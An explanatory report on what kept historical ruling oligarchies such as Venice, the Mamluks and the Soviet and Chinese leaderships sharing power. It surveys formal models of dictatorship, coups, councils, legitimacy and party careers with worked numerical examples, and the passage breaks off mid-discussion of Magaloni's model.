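# What Held Historical Oligarchies Together: Material Dependence, Ideology, Norms and Party Institutions

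## What could hold a ruling group together?

An oligarchy is a government in which a small group rules and no member can simply command the rest. Greeks of the mid-fifth century BCE already sorted governments by whether one man, a few or the many ruled (Simonton 2018, in an excerpt from *Classical Greek Oligarchy*). Small groups have since shared power in merchant republics, military regimes and one-party states, some for a few months and others for centuries. Scholars explain the long-lived groups in two broad ways. Some argue that members shared power because each controlled troops, money or offices that the others could not do without. Others argue that common beliefs, rules of conduct or party institutions also kept members together.

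Either way, it is puzzling that a ruling group holds together, because each member would gain by becoming sole ruler. He would no longer have to divide offices and revenues or win his colleagues' consent, and they all know this about one another. They also have no court above them to enforce a promise to keep sharing power. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023), a review of research on dictatorships, quotes the political scientist Milan Svolik's premise that such regimes lack any independent authority able to enforce agreements among their leading figures, and that violence is the final arbiter. The economist Gordon Tullock wrote in 1987 that "Empirically the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man," which *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin 2008) quotes as the forceful version of a popular view. This happened in Chile, where Augusto Pinochet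 took power in September 1973 as one of four commanders and was president by the end of 1974. But the nobles of Venice shared power for five hundred years.

Under collegial rule, the leading members of a regime decide together and can refuse or remove the top leader. Under personal rule, they can no longer check or remove him. Both terms describe how a regime works in practice, whatever the constitution provides. Stalin kept a Politburo, the top committee of the Soviet party, but its members lived in fear of him. Venice had a doge, a head of state who wore princely robes but could not open official letters on his own.

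A ruling coalition is the set of people whose support the top leader needs to stay in power. Every leader has one, including personal rulers, so belonging to it does not amount to a share in power. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with the selectorate model, in which an incumbent and a challenger bid for supporters with private and public goods, and whoever builds the larger coalition rules. In the next round a new challenger appears and the bidding starts again. Earlier supporters have received their goods but gained no means of stopping the ruler from replacing them. Meng and colleagues call this a pure spoils transfer and reserve the term "power sharing" for deals that also make the ruler worse off if he breaks his word. By that standard, a minister who receives a villa and a government car does not share power if the leader can dismiss him without consequence.

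The political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchy more narrowly, as "the politics of wealth defense by materially endowed actors" (quoted in a review of his book in La Vie des idées). The definition suits billionaires, but it makes material power the essence of oligarchy, so anyone who adopts it cannot ask whether something else held the group together. It would also exclude a Soviet Politburo whose members had high office but no great private fortunes. The reviewer fairly complains that Winters often assumes, without showing it, that rulers were defending their wealth. Robert Michels, an early twentieth-century theorist, made the concept too broad with his "iron law", which holds that a few people end up running every organisation. Simonton objects that the law blurs distinctions that Greeks were ready to fight for, since *oligarchia* meant to them a particular constitution, which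 elites built between the late sixth and mid-fifth centuries BC in reaction to democracy. The definition at the start of this section requires only that the rulers be few and that none of them be master of the others.

### The candidate ties

Separate forces are armed men who obey one member of the group rather than the group or its head. A modern example on a regional scale is the Peshmerga, the militia of Iraq's Kurds. Meng and colleagues write that, because of the Peshmerga, Baghdad would have faced worse consequences for breaking its autonomy deals with the Kurds.

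Separate armed forces are the most direct form of material dependence, in which members of a ruling group need what the others control. Members may also depend on one another for money, officials, information or labour. After 1688, for example, the English Crown could not finance its government without Parliament, which voted one-year budgets.

Ideology is a set of shared beliefs about what the regime is for and who may rule. Nikita Khrushchev appealed to such beliefs in 1956, when he told a Soviet party congress that Stalin's "cult of the individual" violated the party's own teaching. Legitimacy is a belief held lower down the chain of command, by those who carry out orders, that the person giving them has the right to do so. Greek oligarchs sought it from the citizens they had shut out of office but needed in the army. Simonton's *Sōphrōn Eunomia* reconstructs their argument that magistrates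 whose decisions nobody could appeal would apply the laws consistently and keep the troops in order.

A norm is a rule, written or not, that members expect one another to follow and condemn one another for breaking. Under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed Mexico for most of the twentieth century, each president served one six-year term, picked his successor and left office. Institutional habit looks similar from outside, but people follow a habit because they have long done so, without weighing the alternatives each time. Venice chose its doges by the same complicated alternation of lots and ballots from 1268 until the republic fell, and it is hard to believe that every generation of nobles reconsidered the method.

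Party institutions are the committees, votes, posts and career ladders of a ruling party. In Russia in 2006, for instance, special commissions of the United Russia party decided which social projects would receive oil money. Such a party may restrain its leader or merely serve him. Meng and colleagues note that many autocratic ruling parties do not outlive their founder, which suggests that they had little strength of their own.

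These accounts disagree most sharply about weapons. Winters distinguishes warring oligarchies, whose members each fight for their own property, from ruling oligarchies, whose members govern together. In *Ruling Oligarchies* (2011), he explains that cooperation in the second kind is accompanied by changes in members' role in providing armed force, which reduce the danger that they will attack one another. *Sultanistic Oligarchies* (2012), another chapter of the book, makes the stronger claim that collective rule is stable only if the members at least partly disarm. Winters uses Rome as a warning. On his account, the republic carefully regulated armed force in the city and command of the armies, and it broke down when Julius Caesar and others gained private command of legions.

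Meng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for regimes with weak institutions. They argue that a deal can be self-enforcing there only if the ruler's partners have armed means to defend their share, for example when one of them runs the defence ministry and deals directly with the senior officers. They concede that an officer who can defend his share can also seize everyone else's, a danger Rome illustrates. The two positions are compatible if strong institutions can replace private arms. The main dispute is whether institutions can do this without being backed by force.

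In practice, a single tie seldom works alone. Greek oligarchs kept themselves equal through secret voting, laws against luxurious display and officials who settled quarrels early, and when a member still overreached, the others united to drive him into exile (Rhodes 2017, *Matthew Simonton*, a review of Simonton's book). These are all rules, but exile is backed by force. It comes close to what theorists call a self-enforcing rule, one that members keep because each expects the others to act against a breach. Most of the formal theory rests on one form of this idea, the threat of removal, in which the leader believes there is a chance that his colleagues could and would overthrow him if he took more than his share.

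Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, describe another mixture in regimes that began as rebellions. During a long war the rebel leader has to give his commanders real control to win battles, and after victory the two sides trust their bargain because of their history together. When such a regime holds together, a historian cannot easily tell how much the commanders' troops contributed and how much the trust did.

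### Two kinds of survival

Writers on oligarchy often confuse the survival of the ruling class with the survival of power-sharing within it. The class survives if the same sort of people, recruited in the same way, still hold the government. Either outcome can occur without the other. After Caesar and his successors, the Roman rich still had their estates and senators still held high office, but one man held power over them. Winters calls this type a sultanistic oligarchy, in which the wealthy are disarmed or outgunned and a single stronger oligarch protects them. In Venice, by contrast, the nobles were still deliberating and voting together when a French army threatened the city in 1797, and in their last vote they abolished their own rule.

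Greek oligarchies could fail in two ways. According to Rhodes's summary, a shock from outside might let one oligarch gain an advantage over the others and make himself tyrant, which ended the sharing of power. Or a quarrel might lead one of them to seek the support of the common people and lead them against the oligarchy, which threatened the whole class. In *Classical Greek Oligarchy*, Simonton argues that oligarchs designed institutions both to stop the majority from acting together and to sustain cooperation among themselves. Rhodes thinks that Simonton takes the argument too far in places, sometimes using examples from tyrannies, and adds that men who knew no game theory often did by instinct what scholars can now rationalise. These criticisms do not undermine the distinction between controlling the majority and keeping the oligarchs united.

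A reviewer of the book in VoegelinView observes that the oligarchs' justifications of their rule grew less persuasive as democracy spread through the Greek world. That is evidence about why the many stopped accepting rule by the few, but it does not show that belief had ever stopped one oligarch from turning on another. Likewise, a ruling party's seventy years in office do not by themselves show that its leaders shared power throughout, and for part of the Soviet party's time in office they plainly did not.

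### Four cases

**The Venetian nobility.** Venice was a merchant republic under an elected doge, who served for life under the supervision of several councils. From 1297, its nobles restricted membership of the Great Council, which filled the offices of state, to a closed list of families. The republic ended in 1797, when the Great Council gave way to Napoleon. Winters classifies Venice as a ruling oligarchy.

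**The Mamluk emirs.** Slave dealers brought the Mamluks to Egypt as boys, and their masters trained them as soldiers and then freed them. They ruled Egypt and Syria under a sultan from 1250 until an Ottoman invasion ended the sultanate in 1517. Their senior officers, the emirs, kept mounted troops of their own. In *Political Violence and Ideology in Mamluk Society*, Beaumont (2004) quotes the earlier historian Stanley Lane-Poole, who wrote that most sultans "died violent deaths at the hands of rival emirs".

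**The Soviet leadership after Stalin.** When Stalin died in March 1953, the men around him began ruling the one-party state he had governed by terror, jointly and through the party's top committee. In 1964 they dismissed the party leader, Khrushchev, who retired with a pension. Leonid Brezhnev replaced him and died in office in 1982. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

**The Chinese Communist Party** has governed China since 1949, and after Mao Zedong's death in 1976 its leaders moved towards collective decisions and, in time, regular handovers of the top post. The publisher's summary of Svolik (2012) cites contemporary China as a country where leadership changes are regular and institutionalised. The book appeared online in November 2012, the month Xi Jinping became general secretary. Xi took a third term in 2022, after the legislature removed the limit on presidential terms, and he still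 leads the party. Tung and Wu use the power-sharing of the years before Xi as a baseline for assessing China under his rule.

Only the Venetian and Mamluk regimes lasted for centuries, and they were very different. The Mamluk regime is also hard to classify as collegial rule. Emirs could remove a sultan, which meets half of the definition, but they settled disputes by murder, so it is not clear that they decided things together.

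### Four observations

The first question in each case is whether the members commanded separate forces. If a group shared power for generations while no member had his own troops, private troops cannot have been necessary, though some other dependence, on money or on officials, may have held the group together instead.

A leader's restraint toward his rivals is evidence of norms only if he had the means to crush them, because otherwise weakness could explain it. The cases to examine are those where one member had enough soldiers, police or popular support to take all the power, whether he took it or held back.

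If power was shared because several members of the ruling group commanded armed men, personal rule should follow soon after one man gains control of the army and police. If power stayed shared after that, something else was holding the group together. The order of events matters, because a leader may gain that control only after his colleagues have stopped resisting him, and it would then be a result of their submission rather than its cause. The question has practical importance because of AI, since a ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials might no longer need the colleagues who now command those people.

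Of the four, the effect of fading belief in the regime's ideas is the hardest to observe. If ideology held the group together, power-sharing should have weakened as conviction did. But officials go on reciting doctrines long after they have stopped believing them, and historians can mistake empty recitation for belief or sincere recitation for empty words. Simonton once took the Greek oligarchs' slogans for empty catchphrases, but he has since written that he was wrong to treat their ideology as a smokescreen, and that they did try to justify their rule to the people beneath them, though without lasting success. Conduct is a better guide to belief than doctrine is. Historians can look for members who gave up something they could have had, or took a risk they could have avoided, because of what they professed.

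## Does power-sharing need a threat of force behind it?

Most formal theorists of dictatorship think power-sharing needs a threat of force behind it. In their models, a leader needs many supporters to win power and has to promise them rewards. Myerson (2019) observes that once the leader has beaten his rivals, he may be able to enjoy power without such broad support, and may then want to neglect the people who put him there. The supporters know this in advance. Since no court can hold the leader to his word, these theorists conclude that only the supporters' ability to overthrow him can. Shared beliefs may make colleagues angrier when the leader breaks a promise, but he can ignore their anger if they cannot act on it.

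### How a leader outgrows his colleagues

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) mathematically models the conflict between a dictator and the ruling coalition that governs with him. The dictator's position gives him chances to gain power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition tries to deter him by threatening a coup.

A leader who already holds the largest share of power still has a reason to take more, because it also protects him. If he puts his own man in charge of a ministry, he gains the ministry's patronage and removes a possible conspirator. He might promise to stop there, but his colleagues have little reason to believe him, because next year he will face the same temptation from a stronger position.

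The dictator's colleagues also see only part of what he does. In their review *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) attribute the dictator's success in Svolik's model to the combination of this imperfect information and promises that nobody can enforce. If the dictator dismisses the head of the secret police, he may be removing an incompetent official or preparing to seize power. Colleagues who rebelled at every such dismissal would often rebel against a dictator who had done nothing wrong, and they could die if a coup failed. So they let some suspicious acts pass, and the dictator can hide a real power grab among them.

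Supporters may also doubt that they would do better under the leader's successor. Gehlbach and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of the selectorate model, the bidding contest for supporters described earlier. A challenger who wins may replace some of the people who helped him with others he prefers. If he needs 10 supporters and can choose them from 100 candidates, a defector has a one in ten chance of being chosen. To win him over, the challenger must therefore promise ten times what the incumbent pays. This lets a leader pay less to ministers he could easily replace and still keep them loyal.

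Svolik classes a dictatorship as contested as long as the threat of a coup remains credible. The leader's colleagues can still remove him, so he has to restrain himself or conceal what he takes. Each power grab they miss or forgive weakens them, which makes a coup less likely to succeed, makes them less willing to attempt one, and makes the next grab safer for him. Eventually they would not move against him even if he took more power openly. Svolik calls this an established dictatorship, and it amounts to personal rule, though the committees may go on meeting as before.

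A coup removes many leaders before they get that far. Two regimes that start with identical arrangements can therefore end up very different because only one leader's early moves gave him away. Svolik uses the model to explain why some dictators last much longer than others and why power becomes more concentrated in some regimes.

In his book, Svolik also discusses the separate problem of controlling the population, and the two problems can interfere with each other. Gehlbach and colleagues cite models in which a regime that relies on the army to put down protest gives the army the means to demand concessions or overthrow the government.

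### The leader's arithmetic

An example invented for this report, much simpler than Svolik's model, shows what the leader weighs. He holds a share s = 0.4 of the power and its rewards, and he can grab a further d = 0.2. His colleagues notice a grab with probability q. If they notice, they rebel and succeed with probability p. He loses everything if the rebellion succeeds and nothing if it fails.

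If he keeps the bargain he has 0.4 for certain. If he breaks it he has 0.6, but only with probability 1 − q × p. He therefore keeps it when

q × p > d / (s + d)

The right-hand side is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Suppose a rebellion would succeed half the time, so p = 0.5. If his colleagues notice only half of all grabs, q × p is 0.25. The grab is then worth 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 to him, which is more than the 0.4 he gets by keeping the bargain, so he breaks it. If they notice nine grabs in ten, q × p rises to 0.45, the grab is worth only 0.33, and he keeps the bargain. His choice changes because his colleagues are better informed, even though neither side has gained any soldiers.

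However, better information does not always preserve the bargain. If p falls to 0.3, the leader breaks it even when his colleagues are certain to notice, because 0.3 is less than one third.

By the same inequality, Svolik's tipping process requires the leader's first grab to weaken his colleagues badly. Suppose that grab succeeds, so that he now holds 0.6 and is considering another 0.2. He has more to lose, so the threat needed to stop him falls from one third to 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter. A larger share by itself therefore makes him more cautious. With q = 0.9, he stops at 0.6 if p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, and he carries on if it has fallen to 0.25. Taking command of the guards regiment in the capital would reduce his colleagues' chances in a coup far more than taking control of the state lottery, which would hardly change them.

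The example leaves out any reluctance the leader may feel about breaking a rule, and such reluctance would make him easier to deter. It also assumes that colleagues who notice a power grab will rebel.

### What councils and parties add

Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, explain when allies would rebel. In their model, the ruler lacks the power to govern alone, so he recruits allies from among many local notables, none of whom matters much nationally. He promises each ally a share of the revenue, posts or favourable policies. In a crisis there is nothing to share, so an ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether times are bad or the ruler has cheated him.

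The allies' only remedy is to back a challenger, and the rebellion succeeds only if enough of them join. An ally gets nothing if he stays loyal and the ruler falls, and he is punished if he joins a rebellion that fails. If everyone knew exactly what the challenger was offering, then over a wide range of offers each ally's choice would depend on whether he expected enough others to rebel. Boix and Svolik think such exact knowledge is unrealistic, because plots are secret and each ally hears a slightly different account of the offer.

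That small private uncertainty gives the allies' problem a single solution. An ally who is exactly undecided treats every level of turnout as equally likely. He joins if the challenger's offer is worth more than ρ × (b + r), where ρ is the fraction of allies needed for success, b is what the ruler pays a loyal ally and r is the punishment for failure. Suppose that half the allies must join and that b and r both equal 1. An ally whom the ruler has paid will rebel only for an offer above 1, while one cheated of his payment will rebel for anything above 0.5. A challenger offering 0.8 therefore brings down the ruler only if he has cheated his allies. But if the ruler can double the punishment to 2, even cheated allies will rebel only for an offer above 1, so he can cheat them safely.

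Regular meetings make the threat of rebellion easier to use. When a council, politburo or legislature has rules about who attends and how it decides, allies learn more about what there is to share and can see when the ruler breaks the rules. In the earlier example, this raises q. Meetings also protect an honest ruler, whose allies might otherwise mistake a bad year for theft and rebel, so he has his own reason to create a body that can check him. But Boix and Svolik find that the benefit depends on the balance of power. If that balance shifts far enough towards the ruler, the threat of rebellion is no longer credible and he abandons the institutions.

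Gehlbach and colleagues reach a similar result by simplifying a model of Myerson's, in which a leader needs the help of two notables against two successive challenges. In an illustrative example, helping costs a notable 3 each time, and the leader's survival to the end is worth 4 to each notable and 5 to the leader. He is safe if both help, survives with probability 0.7 if only one does, and falls if neither does. Helping twice costs a notable 6, but the leader's survival is worth only 4 to him, so the leader must pay each notable 2 after the first challenge.

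Paying both leaves him with 1. If he cheats one of them and keeps the other's support, he can expect 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5, so he cheats. If a council lets each notable learn whether the other has been paid, both can desert him after a single default, so he pays. The council makes this difference only for leaders of middling strength. If one notable's help gave him only an even chance of survival, cheating would bring him just 0.5, and he would pay without a council. If it gave him a chance of 0.8, each notable would gain by helping him even if the other deserted, so the threat to desert would not be credible.

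In both models the notables need the strength to remove the leader, but the models differ on whether that strength is enough to make them act together. In the middle range of the Myerson model, each notable will help if he expects the other to help and desert if he expects the other to desert. A shared understanding that cheating one of them is a reason for both to leave determines which they do, and such an understanding is close to a norm. Boix and Svolik accept that this could happen in principle, but they doubt that such understandings decide many rebellions when the stakes are so high. They think the distribution of power and the rewards on offer do. Their argument is persuasive for plots that spread privately, but weaker for a formal session in which one member denounces the leader in front of the others, because everyone present then knows what everyone else has heard.

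### Which groups can hold together

The discussion so far has assumed one leader and a set of allies. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) ask what happens when there is no appointed leader and no agreement can be enforced. Each member of the group has a fixed amount of power, and any set of members with more combined power than the rest can eliminate them. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, but none can make a binding promise not to turn on the others next.

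Two members cannot share power unless they are exactly equal, because the stronger removes the weaker, but three unequal members can. If their powers are 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker members could together remove the strongest, but the man with 4 would then remove the man with 3. The weakest foresees this and refuses, so all three survive. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. The members don't need trust or a common creed, only the foresight that they might be next. If the weakest man were too short-sighted to see this, he would join the plot, and the junta would shrink to one man, as Tullock expected.

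Gehlbach and colleagues work through a case with four members, whose powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10. The member with 10 is stronger than any two of the others combined. He would eliminate both partners in a group of three, so nobody will join him in one. But the other three have a combined power of 12, which is enough to remove him, and the trio they then form is stable. The member with 5 would have received 5/22 of the spoils in the full group and now gets 5/12.

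Acemoglu and colleagues suggested that this resembles the fall of Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's former security chief, whom the other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death. Gehlbach and colleagues add a fifth member with a power of 20 to represent Stalin, and the group becomes stable again. This member is stronger than any three of the others combined, so nobody will join him in a smaller group. The other four could defeat him by 22 to 20, but the member with 10 would not agree to it, because the remaining three would then immediately turn on him. If these numbers are roughly right, Beria was safer while Stalin lived. Nobody has measured the power of Politburo members on such a scale, so the case illustrates the logic but does not test it.

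The model assumes that when a member falls, his power disappears with him. If the man with 5 had taken over his fallen rival's forces, he would have had 15 against his partners' combined 7, and the trio would not have lasted. In the historical cases, it therefore matters who inherits a fallen man's troops or police, and a group that wants to go on sharing power has to break them up or put them under joint control.

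Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, models a ruler who can increase her chance of winning a fight whenever an opportunity comes, up to a physical limit that depends on conditions such as military technology, geography and logistics. The opposition therefore has a reason to strike before she grows too strong. If the physical limit is extremely high or extremely low, she cannot credibly commit to restraint, and power-sharing is impossible. Between these extremes, the two sides can settle on a lower, "permissible" limit, where the ruler stops because the opposition would fight if she went further. Several such limits may be possible with the same weapons and terrain, so the balance of force does not by itself determine how much power the ruler ends up with. Unless the physical limit is fairly low, mutual suspicion can also be enough to start a war.

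### The danger of arming allies

Even if allies need force to hold a leader to his bargain, he may refuse to arm them because an armed ally may turn on him. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine, 2024) models this problem.

Suppose an opposition group will revolt unless the ruler gives it a lasting share of power. Suppose also, again for illustration, that a revolt now would succeed with probability 0.4 and destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total to the ruler. If a deal gave the opposition troops that raised its chances to 0.6, it would afterwards accept nothing below 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. That would leave the ruler 0.52, so he would make the deal. If the deal raised its chances to 0.7, the opposition would demand 0.56 and leave him 0.44, so he would rather fight now. Both sides would be better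 off if the opposition could promise to settle for 0.4, but it cannot make that promise binding. Theorists usually worry instead that the ruler will break his word.

In Chad in 1979, the three main warring parties divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among themselves and agreed to merge their forces. Before they did, the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and by 1982 he had won. Medieval kings faced a similar risk, though it developed more slowly. They were short of coin and paid their supporters in land, which became the base of a hereditary nobility with its own armies. The Capetian kings of France, whose dynasty began in the tenth century, were for centuries weaker than the greatest duchies, such as Burgundy.

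Paine argues that sharing force can work. Where institutions are weak, armed partners leave the ruler fewer chances to go back on a deal, as Meng and colleagues also argue. But the partners' arms must do more to protect them than to tempt them to attack, and the ruler must still prefer the deal to a fight. Venice and the Mamluk sultanate are a useful comparison because the emirs had private troops and the Venetian nobles did not. Rulers have also found ways to avoid the problem, such as appointing loyalists to posts that call for competence. Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain this partly by the ruler's concern for his own survival in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of this research.

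### What the theory predicts

Of these models, only the stricter claim of Meng and colleagues requires members to have private arms, and only where institutions are weak. In Boix and Svolik's model, each notable is insignificant alone, and it is enough that many together could bring the ruler down. A group without private troops could therefore fit that model if its members could turn a common army against their leader. Acemoglu and colleagues' model adds the condition that no member can defeat all the others combined.

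If power-sharing depends on a threat of force, a leader who could safely take all power should do so, and one who held back would be evidence against the theory. But his restraint proves little if seizing power was possible but risky. In Luo's model, the ruler often has the means to take more but stops because she expects a fight. Historians therefore have to estimate what would have happened after a seizure by looking at who commanded the garrison and whether earlier plots had succeeded. They cannot infer from a leader's restraint that his colleagues were strong, because that assumes the theory being tested.

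If Boix and Svolik are right, councils should no longer be able to constrain the leader once his colleagues' chances of winning a coup have fallen far enough, which may happen through a series of small appointments. Their account of institutions would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, if a council kept overruling a leader for decades after he had secured control of the army and the police.

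Fading ideological belief should make little difference as long as the balance of force stays the same. Boix and Svolik allow that allies may value their share for ideological reasons, so an official who has stopped believing might want more money for his loyalty, but he would be no less able to rebel.

All of these models leave much of what determines p unexplained. They treat power as something a member has, like money, but a general's power consists of the men who would march on the capital if he told them to. Whether they would march depends partly on their pay and their fear of punishment, and perhaps also on whether they think he has the right to give the order. Gehlbach and colleagues mention work on how the possible treachery of a dictator's lieutenants limits his ability to defend himself, but that work does not explain why ordinary soldiers obey.

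Trust among the allies is also largely missing from the equations. A plotter must confide in a colleague who could gain by informing on him. Luo suggests that a shared past helps, and interprets the finding that former rebels are more likely to share power as a sign that fighting together had made them less suspicious of each other. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part I*, summarizing research by Leber and colleagues, makes a related point about the "old guard", established figures with their own followers who can hold a new autocrat in check. To do so, they need experience, networks of loyal subordinates and often trust in one another.

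## How can beliefs, norms or a party restrain rulers?

The models in the last section mostly assume that soldiers obey their commanders, and several assume that allies who catch the leader cheating will act together. Writers who think that power-sharing rests on more than force try to explain why soldiers obey and why allies act together. Some add that a leader may hold back even when nobody could stop him. These explanations describe four different mechanisms, which historians often group under one word, such as "culture". The first is conviction, which means that the leader does not want to break the rule. The second is coordination, in which his colleagues use a known rule to judge when to move against him together. The third is legitimacy, which determines whose orders armed men will follow. The fourth is the party, which can offer its members careers worth more to them than a plot.

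### Conviction

A leader acts from conviction if he would follow a rule even when his colleagues could not punish him for breaking it. He may believe that governing alone betrays the cause, or he may be ashamed to cheat men he has worked with for thirty years.

There is good evidence that people in general care about fairness. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014), a review of theories of law, describes experiments from many cultures in which people had to divide a sum of money or contribute to a common fund. The participants tended to prefer fair solutions and punished bad behaviour even at their own expense. Hadfield and Weingast object that theorists who start from such preferences have not explained where they come from. The experiments are also a weak guide to dictators. The participants had little to gain by cheating and had not been chosen for their ambition,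 whereas a man who reaches the top of a dictatorship has usually beaten many rivals.

A long-lived oligarchy that relies on conviction alone also needs many scrupulous leaders in succession. Suppose that nine leaders in ten would keep the rule from conviction and the tenth would seize power if he could. The chance that ten leaders in a row are all scrupulous is about 35 percent (0.9^10), and for twenty it is about 12 percent. The group would therefore have to be extremely good at choosing its leaders.

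The convictions of a leader's colleagues can also matter. The earlier arithmetic assumed that colleagues who notice a power grab will rebel, but a cautious minister might prefer to keep his post. A minister who thinks the grab is shameful and is willing to suffer for opposing it is more likely to rebel. His belief restrains the leader only because he and others like him can harm the leader.

### A rule that tells colleagues when to act

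Twelve ministers may be strong enough together to remove the leader and still do nothing, because each is waiting for the others to act. If everybody knows that a leader must retire at seventy, the ministers do not need secret messages to learn that he has broken the rule. When he stays in office past that birthday, each minister sees it and knows that the others do too.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this type. Officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest, but citizens have trouble creating that interest because they are in unequal positions. A ruling group can have the same trouble. If the leader moves half of the navy minister's budget to the army minister, the two ministers will act together against him only if the army minister sees the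 transfer as a threat to himself as well.

A shared rule can persuade someone to join in punishing a ruler who breaks it. In their theory of law, Hadfield and Weingast assume neither a central enforcer nor people who are naturally inclined to obey. Ordinary members of a community punish offenders by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputation, and they need a common standard of what deserves punishment. To work, the standard has to be clear, stable and open. A rule that the leader must not "abuse his position" is nearly useless, since his friends and enemies will disagree about when he has broken it.

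The rules can also be informal. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader needs a court where his chief supporters meet regularly and can judge how he treats them. In Myerson's model, the ruler of an island collects an income and occasionally has to fight a challenger. Captains bring their men into these battles in return for a promised share of the income. Myerson compares leaders by what the captains can do when the ruler cheats one of them.

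An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain deserts him, but the others don't find out. In a weak court, the other captains do find out, and none of them will fight for him when the next challenger arrives. In a strong court, the captains' loss of confidence immediately brings on a challenge, and the ruler falls.

In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 per period and a challenger arrives once every five periods on average. Each side has 30 captains, who will fight only if their leader promises them 2.5 each per period, so the ruler owes 75 and keeps 15. By Myerson's formulas, continuing to pay them is worth 100 to him over the long run. If he stops paying, he keeps the full 90 each period until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360, so a weak court cannot make him pay. In a strong court he would get nothing if he stopped paying,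 so he pays.

The leader himself has reason to want the strong court, because captains who expect to be cheated will not join him. In this example, an absolute leader cannot recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, while a leader with a weak court can recruit until they have about 16.

Myerson calls the standards that a leader must meet to keep his supporters' trust the leader's "personal constitution". Like the two notables in the earlier model, each captain supports the leader only while he expects the others to, so a breach ends their support if they all expect it to. They could have come to treat a different breach this way, so custom largely decides what the personal constitution covers. A leader may be able to rob outsiders without losing support, because no supporter sees the robbery as a warning to himself. He may also be unable to violate a written constitution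 if he has sworn to uphold it so often that his supporters would feel cheated too.

Custom can also change how much the leader gets. In Myerson's example, if the captains expect only the minimum that makes them fight, the result is a ruler with 30 captains. If only their expectations change, so that they expect equal shares on the same island with the same dangers, the result is an oligarchy of 18 captains who receive 5 each, with no ruler. The oligarchs keep their number down because every recruit must receive a full share, even though a smaller group is weaker in battle.

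A court cannot restrain a ruler if its members are afraid to talk to one another. Myerson acknowledges that tyrants such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers, and explains that they spread suspicion to keep others from combining against them. He treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which the early supporters misjudged their leader. These misjudgments may be more common than he implies, because the supporters of a rebel leader often know him only as a comrade in arms, and they may learn little from his conduct in wartime about how he will behave in office.

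Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, points out that elites have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks. If they make the leader too weak to punish a treacherous general, the general may threaten them.

### Whom armed men obey

In 1741 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few, when the many are stronger. He answered that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. *Of the First Principles of Government* gives the example of the sultan of Egypt, who might drive his unarmed subjects like animals but must have led his Mamluk soldiers "like men, by their opinion". Fear cannot be the whole explanation, because one man can overpower only a few people by himself, so a tyrant can frighten a population only if others already obey him.

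Hume's argument is a strong one against treating soldiers as something a leader simply owns, but it does not show that soldiers must think their ruler has a right to command, because Hume uses "opinion" broadly. He separates an opinion of right from an opinion of interest, which is the belief that the present government is useful and that no other easily available would be better. A colonel who obeys because he expects any replacement to be just as bad holds an opinion of interest. Only the opinion of right matches legitimacy as defined earlier. Hume also says a ruler's power over one man can rest on what that man presumes others think.

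Myerson builds an account of legitimacy on this last idea. Two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they will fight and both will lose. If a recognised leader awards the field to one of them, the other gives way because he expects the first to insist. Each obeys because he thinks the other will, and neither needs to admire the leader or fear his police. For Myerson, legitimacy is whatever makes people look to a particular person for such decisions, such as belonging to a family they have long regarded as royal.

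The difference matters in a coup. Suppose a minister orders a colonel to arrest the head of government. If the colonel considers only what the other colonels will do, a false radio report that the garrison has changed sides may be enough to persuade him to make the arrest. If he believes the head of government is entitled to office, he may refuse even after hearing that everyone else has given in.

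In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept a ruler's right to command: long custom, a leader's extraordinary personal qualities, and rules that assign powers to an office. He also recognised that officials serve for pay and honour. The distinction between the three grounds matters to a ruling group because its members usually have to give orders through an office. If soldiers obey whoever holds the office, a committee can dismiss a commander and his successor can move the troops the same day, but if they obey the commander personally, the committee members may be killed for voting to dismiss him. Legitimacy can therefore protect collegial rule if the soldiers think the committee has the right to decide, or help a popular leader crush the committee if they think he does.

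Hume extends the argument to property, writing that a class can own much of a country's wealth for centuries without governing it if the original constitution gave the class no share in power. Its members would have no pretext for claiming authority, and the public is attached to the old government. A class that starts with even a small constitutional share can expand it much more easily, as the English House of Commons did. This makes it hard to infer political power directly from wealth, because the rich may also need a recognised right to be consulted.

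### Careers in a party

*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) begins with a dictator and a potential rival. The rival can build a secret organisation, with contacts in the army and men of his own, or he can work within the regime. If he works within the regime, he cannot overthrow the dictator, so the dictator has no reason to give him anything. The rival foresees this, so he has a reason to plot. Paying him once he is strong does not help, because a rival who expects to win by force will take the money and rebel anyway.

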